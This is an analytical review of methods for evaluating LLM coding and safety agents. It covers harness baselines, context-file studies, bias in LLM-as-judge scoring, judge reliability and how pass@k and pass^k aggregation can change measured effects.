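Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best of the published agents. The 2024 preprint of *AI Agents That Matter* reports that warming had an average accuracy of 93.2% and cost $2.45 for the whole benchmark. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS over 50 times as much. Plain retries like warming could match the large gains that planning and reflection had seemed to produce over a single call to the model.

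These results come from older models on easy problems, where scores above 90% left little room for a more elaborate agent to do better. Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection might still help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. All three simple agents also relied on tests that came with the problem, so a developer whose project has no tests could not use them in the same way.

The same issue arises when several agents share a task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with groups of agents on questions that require combining several facts. With the same budget of thinking tokens, single agents matched or outperformed the groups across several model families. The paper proposes an explanation from information theory, which is that a message between agents cannot contain more information about the question than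 the material it is based on, so dividing the work adds points where information can be lost. The finding may not extend to tasks where agents can work on separate parts of a large project.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) explains that "equal budget" can mean several things. An earlier study of single and multiple agents matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, but the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a group with a central coordinator averaged 27.7. The 2026 study instead limits the total tokens that the agents write in each episode, including hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other.

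That rule suits a study of communication between agents, but it would suit the test-running sentence less well. The model has to read the test output, and a limit on written tokens alone leaves out the cost of reading four thousand lines at every attempt. For a developer's decision, matching the total cost in dollars is more useful, though prices change and differ between providers.

### One baseline for many harnesses

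*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, measures many harnesses against a single baseline. Its data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. On most of these benchmarks, each model ran in both a general-purpose harness and one designed for that benchmark. In the general-purpose harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code.

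Most of the specialised harnesses improved accuracy on average, though some used many more tokens. In the strongest cases, switching harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, switching helped some models and hurt others.

Gundlach and colleagues stress that many of these results are relative to HAL's general-purpose harness. They note that many of the other harnesses would look far better against a baseline that allowed no tool calls. They would presumably look worse against a stronger general-purpose harness.

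The choice of baseline doesn't affect the difference between two harnesses that run the same model on the same benchmark. If one beats the baseline by 12 points and the other by 9, the first is 3 points better whatever the baseline scored. But most of the specialised harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so few such comparisons are possible.

Whole harnesses also differ in many components, including the tools, as in Starace's GAIA study. Gundlach and colleagues did not have detailed enough data to separate the components, so a developer can use their results to choose a product but not to decide which parts of it to copy.

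### Context files and project documentation

Context files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, give coding agents standing information about a project, such as its structure, conventions and test commands. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

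The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no context files of their own, and 138 tasks from a new benchmark, CTXBench, whose projects do. On both sets, the researchers compared having no file with having one that the agent had generated. On CTXBench they also tested the developers' own files. Each agent attempted each task once per condition. These are the average effects over the four agents:

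| Task set and comparison | Success, in points | p-value | Cost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file or none | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% | < 0.00001 |
| CTXBench, generated file or none | −1.8 | 0.37 | +23% | 0.0006 |
| CTXBench, developers' file or none | +2.4 | 0.21 | +19% | 0.013 |
| CTXBench, developers' file or generated file | +4.2 | 0.038 | not tested | |

The developers' files did significantly better than the generated files, by 4.2 points, but not significantly better than no file. The results are therefore more useful to a developer deciding who should write the file than whether to have one. Even the evidence for the 4.2-point difference is modest, since only that test, out of four on success, had a p-value below 0.05.

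Gloaguen and colleagues detected no significant effect of context files on performance, which is a safer claim than their conclusion that the files do not improve it. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval from very roughly −1 to +6 points, which includes no effect but also a gain that many developers would want. For generated files on CTXBench, the same calculation gives about −6 to +2 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The results for individual agents are even less certain. With the developers' files, the success rate of Qwen3-30B-Coder rose from 45.7% to 53.6% and that of Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.2% to 70.3%, but each of these rates has a standard error of about 4 points.

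The evidence on cost is much stronger. On SWE-bench Lite, for example, a generated file raised Sonnet 4.5's average cost per task from $1.30 to $1.51. The agents followed the files, which led them to run more tests and read more of the code. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise.

In a follow-up experiment close to the running example, the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Compared with this shortened file, the full file raised the cost by about 26% on CTXBench and 19% on SWE-bench Lite. With the full file, success was 1.4 points higher on CTXBench and 3.4 points lower on SWE-bench Lite. Neither difference was significant, so any effect of the testing instructions on success was too small for the experiment to detect.

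In the "no file" condition, the agent still had the projects' ordinary documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether this mattered by deleting the documentation after generating the context files, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The generated files had apparently repeated information that the projects already contained. Adding the test-running sentence in harness B has the same problem, because that harness runs the tests anyway. A developer with a poorly documented project might gain from a generated file even though the main comparison found no benefit.

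### Shorter runs in one study, higher costs in another

An earlier study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had seemed to find that context files save resources. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues ran Codex with gpt-5.2-codex on 124 code changes from 10 projects, with and without the developers' context file. With the file, the median run time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. Both reductions were statistically significant, but the paper gives no intervals.

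In both studies, the comparison runs used the same project with only the context file deleted, so the choice of comparison does not explain why the results disagree. But Lulla and colleagues measured run time and tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured steps and cost in dollars. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the median total token count rose by 1.3%, although the mean fell by about 10%. An agent can finish sooner by writing less and still read as much as before.

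The tasks and files differed too. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, whereas the average change in CTXBench was 119 lines. They also kept only context files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suggest that such files save agents from having to explore the project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this and found that a context file did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps agents took to reach the relevant code.

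The two studies also conflict less when the agents are similar. Gloaguen and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 in Codex cost an average of $0.54 ± 0.23 with the developers' files and $0.38 ± 0.11 without a file. These margins are too wide to show that the cost rose for that agent. Nobody has repeated either study while changing only the tasks, the files or the outcome measured, so the reason the results differ is unknown. Lulla and colleagues did not score correctness. They inspected 50 outputs only to check that the agent had made a serious attempt, so their study does not show whether the faster runs were as successful.

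### Changing how the file arrives

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of delivering information to coding agents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 worked on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, drawn from three projects, with three runs of each task per condition. The agent had no context file in the first condition. In the second, the harness put the whole file into the prompt, and in the third, the agent received a hint that it could look things up in a set of wiki pages.

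| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on request | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and not significant. Khatri resampled the tasks and reports that the differences lie within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. But in a simulation in the same paper, an experiment of this size detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The bounds are narrow because most tasks passed every time or failed every time in all three conditions, so resampling them produces little variation. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive and estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

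The wiki condition also changed how the agent received the material and, for two of the three projects, how much material there was. For those two projects, the wiki was about 10 and 18 times as long as the context file. For the third, it contained the same text. A difference between these conditions could therefore come from either change.

Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies disagreed partly because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude agents, and different tasks are difficult for each. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude Code as well as Codex with two models.

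One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run with the file in its prompt and 3.67 times without it. Runs with the file were also about 23% shorter. The warning plausibly led the agent to choose smaller sets of tests, but this was an exploratory finding on five tasks and was not statistically significant. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, context files led agents to run more tests. Whether a context file increases or reduces testing may therefore depend on the information it gives about the tests and on how often the agent would run them without it.

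## The evaluator that scores the runs

When all the runs have finished, the researcher in the running example has two sets of changed code, one from agents that received the sentence "run the tests before you finish" and one from agents that did not. An evaluator has to turn each changed code base into a pass or a fail. Suppose the evaluator is a model used as a judge. The researcher then has to settle five things:

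- the evidence that the judge receives, which may be only the changed code, or also the commands the agent ran and the closing message in which it describes its work
- the rubric, which defines success, for example as "fixes the reported bug without breaking anything else"
- the judge itself, down to the model version and settings
- the parser, a small program that finds the verdict in the judge's reply
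- the rule for unclear cases, such as a reply with no verdict in it, which the researcher could count as a fail, send back to the judge or leave out

A hidden test suite has similar parts. Its evidence is how the code behaves, its rubric is the list of expected test results, and a parser reads the test log.

The added sentence can affect the score through the agent's final message as well as through its code. An agent that received the sentence will often end by saying that all tests pass, and a judge that reads this message may be more likely to pass the run.

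### When both arms have the same error rates

Two rates describe an evaluator's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)
= (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If both rates are the same with and without the intervention, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm from the other:

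measured effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

Suppose the sentence raises the true success rate from 50% to 60%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The measured rates are 55% and 62%, so a true effect of 10 points appears as 7 points. The random error in the difference stays about the same, so the researcher needs about twice as many runs to detect the smaller effect. If the judge guessed at random, the multiplier would be zero and no number of runs would be enough to detect the effect.

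In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. These error rates shrink a measured effect to about 0.9 of its true size, so an intervention that truly added 10 points would appear to add about 9. This assumes the errors are spread evenly across the checklist lines, but 25 of the judge's 85 errors came from five of the 130 lines. If an intervention mainly changed results on those five lines, its measured effect would shrink more.

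The same formula applies to tests. In audits of coding benchmarks, OpenAI found hidden tests that rejected correct fixes, which lowers sensitivity, and weak tests that passed incomplete fixes, which lowers specificity.

### When the intervention changes the error rates

Now suppose the sentence does nothing for the code. Agents fix half of the bugs with or without it. But agents that received it write careful closing messages that list the tests they ran, and the judge passes more of their failed runs:

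| | Bugs truly fixed | Fixed bugs that the judge passes | Unfixed bugs that the judge passes | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| With the sentence | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The researcher would report a false gain of 10 points, and more runs would only make it look more certain. Even if the sentence had lowered the true success rate to 45%, the measured rate would be 62.5%, an apparent gain of 7.5 points.

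Let s be the judge's sensitivity in both arms, f₀ and f₁ the shares of failed runs that it passes without and with the sentence, and p₀ and p₁ the true success rates. Then

measured effect = (s − f₀)(p₁ − p₀) + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − p₁)

Only the second part is spurious. It is proportional to the share of runs that fail, so it is largest on hard tasks. With the rates in the table, it adds 10 points when agents fix half of the bugs and 2 points when they fix 90%.

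A parser can cause the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared commercial agent frameworks using a program that took a lone capital letter in the reply as the answer to a multiple-choice question. When a reply began with a phrase like "I can determine that", the program recorded the answer as "I". Replies averaged 765 characters in one framework and were typically a single letter in another, so nearly all of these errors occurred in the framework with longer replies. The frameworks appeared to differ by 48 percentage points on factual questions, but restricting the program to valid letters cut the gap to 15 points. A reanalysis under hundreds of alternative statistical choices had not exposed the bug, which was found only when someone read the raw replies beside their scores.

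### Six models in four configurations

The main experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how the form of a question, the harness and the scoring method can all affect the same number. The study gave 2,617 benchmark questions to six models in four configurations, which left 60,112 scored evaluations after exclusions. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in the versions available in February 2026.

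In the simplest configuration, the model answered directly. In the second, it could reason in a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. Another added a critic, the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements, and then let the first model revise its answer once. The last, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate calls of the model (the workers), and combined the results in a final call.

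Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and a program scored them by comparing the chosen letter with an answer key. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The fourth benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash judged these replies after a program had removed traces of the harness and the model's reasoning from them.

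Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce was 7.3 points below direct answering (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The losses for ReAct and the critic were both 0.8 points. The study used an equivalence test to decide whether such differences were negligible. This test checks whether the 90% interval for the effect lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance, here 2 points either way. A non-significant difference would not have been enough, because a small study can miss a large effect. The intervals ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both passed. Both effects were also statistically significant, which is consistent with this result because an effect can be real and still too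 small to matter.

This equivalence holds for the average over these four benchmarks, but often not for a single benchmark:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (equivalent) | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (equivalent) | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 (equivalent) | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Refusals | −5.24 | −0.48 (equivalent) | +6.68 |

Only four of the twelve comparisons pass the test. The critic's small average effect combines a loss of 7.55 points on BBQ with gains on two other benchmarks, so a developer worried about bias could not rely on it.

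The loss on BBQ also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Some BBQ passages do not contain the answer, so the correct choice is to say that it can't be determined. On these questions, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage does contain the answer, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. If the benchmark had included only the first kind of question, the critic would have scored well for making models more cautious, and the wrong answers this caution caused would not have been measured.

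A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions are the reason. It kept the number of calls constant and changed only how insistently the instructions asked the model to check for bias. Compared with a direct answer, the most insistent version lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, while minimal instructions changed it by less than 4 points.

### The answer options that map-reduce dropped

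Map-reduce did badly partly because the workers often did not receive the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original questions contained recognisable options, but such options appeared in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers therefore answered something like an open question, and the final call, which had the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

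The study tested this explanation by putting the options back into every worker's prompt. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
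| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Dropped options seem to explain most of the loss for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The test does not isolate the effect of the dropped options, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options. A smaller comparison on 50 BBQ questions is consistent with the explanation. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 28 points under the study's own map-reduce but by only 4 points under a commercial version whose workers received the original question.

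The 7.3-point loss is therefore real for anyone who puts multiple-choice questions through this harness. It is not evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe for users who ask open questions, because those questions have no answer options that could be lost.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2%, but raised Llama 4's share from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with valid data on these questions rose by 0.4 points. An exploratory analysis suggests one possible reason for the difference, which is how often the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions. When they did, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus included such details about twice as often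 as Llama did. But DeepSeek included them more often than Opus and lost only 4.2 points, so this cannot be the whole reason.

Claude Opus 4.6 also did much of the programming for the experiment, which might have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points and still highly significant, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant.

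Because of these differences between benchmarks, the study argues against combining its results into one safety score per model. It estimates that even eight harnesses and twelve benchmarks would raise the generalizability coefficient of such a score only from 0.251 to about 0.51.

### The same questions in two formats

The map-reduce result prompted a further experiment on how much the answer options themselves matter. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers. AI facts and MMLU, which test knowledge, served as comparisons.

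| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| AI facts | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The gaps are about 5 to 20 points, except on the AI facts, where the difference was not significant. They can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than any other model in multiple choice (57.1%), but Opus 4.6 did so most often when models answered in their own words (75.0%).

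But the evaluator changed along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a judge model scored the free-form answers using a different rubric for each benchmark. The gaps therefore include both any change in the models' behaviour and the difference between the two evaluators.

The earlier formula suggests how large the second part could be. Suppose the models behaved identically in both formats, the key was always right, and the judge never rejected a good answer. The judge would then produce the whole sycophancy gap if it passed about 30% of the sycophantic answers. It would have to pass about 85% of the biased answers to produce the BBQ gap, which is much less plausible unless its rubric and the key define bias differently. Another language model checked the judge's verdicts on 30 free answers to BBQ and found none that were wrongly lenient. Human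 scores for a sample of replies in both formats would be better evidence.

Some of the MMLU gap came from converting the questions to a free-answer format. Three of the 50 questions still referred to options that the free-answer version no longer had. Without these three, the gap for direct answers fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

The experiment also compared direct answers with a harness in which three workers each received the full question and a fourth call combined their answers. In multiple choice, both arms gave 772 good answers out of 1,100. In free text, the harness gave 837 and direct answers 843. Changing the format and evaluator raised both scores by about the same amount, so the measured effect of the harness changed little.

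### A keyword classifier in place of a judge

The choice of evaluator changed several effects on the refusal benchmark. An earlier version of the paper scored these replies with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, while the final version used the judge model. The two evaluators' verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

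The keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It flagged 39.3% of the intermediate calls as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. For DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests, the program showed a fall of 14.2 points and the judge a rise of 3.6. A 28.6-point drop in agreement disappeared under the judge, and a distinction between three types of model held up clearly only for clear-cut requests. The fifth finding, a drop in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, was similar with both evaluators (15.3 and 13.7 points).

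*Safety Under Scaffolding* attributes the problem to long reasoning, which a keyword program can misclassify as partial compliance. If an agent writes more reasoning in one harness than in another, the program's error rate differs between them, as in the example of the careful closing messages.

The judge model replaced a cruder method, but it can still be wrong. Opus 4.6 scored a sample of the same replies and agreed well with the judge (kappa 0.86). In a much smaller check of about 50 replies, GPT-5.2 agreed with the judge only moderately (kappa 0.49). That sample contained mostly longer replies, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

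### Why more tasks do not settle a disagreement between judges

Running more tasks averages out some kinds of disagreement between two judges, such as random mistakes on individual tasks. If one judge is stricter than the other with every agent, it lowers both arms' scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

Suppose one judge gives an extra 0.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, to any answer that lists the tests an agent ran. Because the judge does this on every task, adding tasks will not remove the extra points, but only allow them to be measured more precisely.

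Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how much this matters. The study divides the variance in scores among systems, tasks, judges and the interactions between them, where a system is a model with a particular prompt. With n_t tasks, n_j judges and n_r repeated judgments, the error variance of a system's relative score is

σ²(system × task)/n_t + σ²(system × judge)/n_j + σ²(system × task × judge)/(n_t n_j) + σ²(residual)/(n_t n_j n_r)

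Increasing n_t reduces every term except the second. With one judge and unlimited tasks, the generalizability coefficient therefore rises only as far as

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

In the running example, the two systems are the agent with the sentence and the agent without it. If the standard deviation of the system-by-judge term is 0.15 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21 points, from the choice of judge alone. A researcher with one judge and unlimited tasks could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.42 points. Averaging over four independent judges would halve that threshold to about 0.21 points.

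Anand measured these quantities on four sets of tasks, with up to nine judges and three judgments of each answer. With all nine judges, the single-judge ceilings ranged from 0.600 to 0.792, all below the conventional minimum of 0.8. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests to chatbots, one judge needed 153 tasks to match the reliability of two judges on 30 tasks.

The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of judges. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, three of the four ceilings rose above 0.8, and the fourth, for the MT-Bench tasks, reached 0.798. Better instructions also reduced the number of judges needed. On matched material from MT-Bench, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own rubric, scale and reference answers cut it from 18 to 3.

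Asking the judge which of two answers is better almost removed the problem. The ceiling rose to 0.986, though this estimate is based on only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its answer first. If the judge always read the answer from the agent with the added sentence first, the sentence could appear to help when it did nothing. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias.

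Anand also found a technical fault that can make a judge look perfectly consistent. The service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies, and at first it returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeated judgments.

A single judge is enough for someone who only wants to know how that judge will score an agent, for instance because its scores decide which changes a company accepts. The ceiling applies when the judge's scores are used to measure quality in general. A large panel can then remove only the disagreements between its members. If every judge passes more failed runs when the closing message sounds careful, their average will contain the same error.

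### Agreement without validity

Researchers often defend an evaluator by reporting that its verdicts are consistent or that several judges agree. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that such agreement shows little if all the judges receive the same distorted evidence. In one benchmark that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the flight-booking tasks. Two graders applying the benchmark's success rule would agree that these runs had passed.

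Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two judges that each pass 90% of runs at random will agree on 82% of them. Caban selected the papers to cover known problems, so the survey does not estimate how common the omission is in the field.

Caban also proposes multiplying the validity of three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the users and judging the result. If the stages retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic and could not quantify the judging stage for any of the agent benchmarks examined. The product would also be a poor guide to the effect of an intervention, because a fault that affects both arms equally may cancel out when the arms are compared, or may shrink the effect, while a fault in only one arm can create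 an effect.

The Haiku experiment in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows that a consistency statistic can reveal little about a judge's errors. The statistic, KR-20, rises when answers that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish a judge that made mistakes from a perfect one. In simulations with a constant judge error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

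Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate a judge's consistency from its agreement with people. They add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's instructions and test whether its scores stay stable. They compare the judge with human raters only if it passes this test, because a judge can match people's scores on average without scoring consistently. They also treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unsuited to judging. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that this reliability estimate, like KR-20, depends on how much the scored samples differ.

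### Checks against human labels

Human labels can reveal the errors that consistency statistics miss, provided that people label runs from both arms. If s is the share of good runs that the judge passes and f the share of failed runs that it passes, the researcher can recover the true success rate from the measured rate q:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example of the careful closing messages, this gives (55 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 50% without the sentence and (65 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 50% with it, so the false effect disappears.

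The overall agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. The judge was right on 85% of runs without the sentence and 75% with it, or 80% overall. Many researchers would accept that rate, yet the whole measured effect was false. A measured effect can be false even when agreement is equal in both arms. Suppose the true success rate is 50% in both arms and the judge is right on 90% of runs in each. If all its errors are wrongful fails in one arm and wrongful passes in the other, the measured rates are 40% and 60%.

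Estimating separate error rates takes many labels. If people label 100 runs per arm and half of those runs are failures, each false-pass rate comes from about 50 runs. If the two rates were 20% and 40%, the 95% interval for their difference would be about 2 to 38 points, too wide for an accurate correction.

Human labels also can't correct an error that the reviewers share with the judge. A reviewer who reads the same reassuring message as the judge may make the same mistake. The researcher can reduce this risk by hiding the message from the reviewer and having them run the code.

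For some questions, people do not agree well enough to provide a standard. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three people read the same 56 steps of a coding agent's run and use the same written rubric to mark where someone should have interrupted it. They marked 8, 6 and 15 steps, but all three never marked the same step. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047 (like kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge model that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the other two on most of the marked steps.

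Modgil also compared judge models with one annotator's labels. In two runs under nominally identical conditions, a Claude judge recommended that the agent step back and reconsider at 6 steps in the first run and 13 in the second. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed steps and false alarms, fell from 0.545 to 0.222. All of these labels come from a single run of one agent, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. People would also probably agree more often on whether a bug is fixed than on when to interrupt an agent, because the first question is much clearer. Agreement on a rubric item such as whether code is "well tested" may fall somewhere between the two.

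### Checks against outcomes

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by testing what the agent left behind, as CAVE-Bench does by replaying a fixed set of events after each run. In the running example, the researcher would run the changed program on inputs that once triggered the bug, so the agent's closing message could not affect the result.

Such a check can establish whether the program works on those inputs, but not whether it works on others or whether the agent did what the instruction asked. An agent might fix the bug without running any tests, or run them and still leave a fault that none of the inputs triggers. An unfinished run can also look harmless, as with the quarantined files in Hermes.

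If the sentence adds 10 points to the judge's score but nothing to the score on the replayed inputs, the judge may be rewarding the closing message, or the agents may have improved something that the inputs do not test. Having the judge score the same runs again without their closing messages would help distinguish these explanations. If the 10-point gain disappears, the messages produced it.

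## The rule that turns many runs into one number

After the evaluator has scored every run, the researcher in the running example has 1,200 passes and fails. Half come from three runs on each of the 200 bugs with the sentence "run the tests before you finish", and half from three runs on each without it. The researcher's aggregation rule averages them and counts crashes as failures. Other common rules, applied to the same results, can change the size of the effect or even its sign.

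### Success on average, at least once and every time

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

With k = 1 both equal p, so researchers often call the mean success rate pass@1.

Suppose there are only two tasks. Without the sentence, the agent succeeds half the time on each. With it, the agent always succeeds on the first task but only one time in ten on the second:

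| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| With the sentence | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Effect | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +0.38 |

A developer who sends each bug to the agent once and wants as many fixes as possible needs the mean. By that measure, the sentence helps slightly.

A developer who can run three attempts per bug should use pass@3 and leave the sentence out, provided they can recognise a correct fix, for example with a reliable set of tests. If they have to choose among the three attempts at random, their chance of getting a correct fix is only the mean success rate.

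The last column matters to someone whose agent repeats the same job unattended, such as a nightly update where a single failure does damage. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends pass^k for agents that work without supervision, and pass@k where a person can pick the best of several outputs.

The formulas apply to each task separately, before averaging. Putting the mean of 0.55 into the formula for pass@3 gives 0.91, which would suggest that the sentence raised pass@3 when it actually lowered it to 0.64. Readers therefore can't work out pass@3 or pass^3 from a published mean alone. The formulas also fail if attempts are not independent, for instance when one network outage spoils all three.

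### Estimating these rates from a few runs

Researchers don't know p. They know only that an agent succeeded c times in n runs, and they have two common ways to estimate pass^k from that. One is to use the observed success rate and calculate (c/n)^k. The other is to take every possible group of k runs out of the n and count the share of groups in which all k succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

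Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the average of this estimate over repeated evaluations is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The two methods can disagree widely. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Counting groups gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, while 0.8^8 is about 17%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. For ten runs of such an agent, counting groups would give an estimate of 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. Over many repetitions, these estimates would average 17%, while estimates from (c/n)^8 would average about 29%.

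Counting groups is therefore right on average but very noisy for a single task when k is close to n. Averaging over many tasks reduces that noise, but it does not remove the upward bias of the other method, which uses observed success rates. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and used that second method to report a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2. The model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

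The same benchmark shows how much a ranking can depend on the rule. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by mean score and second by pass^20.

### Changes that help one rule and hurt another

Those figures compare models, but *Claw-Eval* (2026) comes closer to measuring an intervention, because it compared agents' runs with and without injected errors. In an additional group of models, the errors lowered pass@3 by 3.1 points on average and pass^3 by 9.3 points. The agents could usually still succeed at least once in three attempts, but they succeeded in all three less often. A developer who read only the pass@3 result would underestimate how much the errors reduce an unattended agent's reliability.

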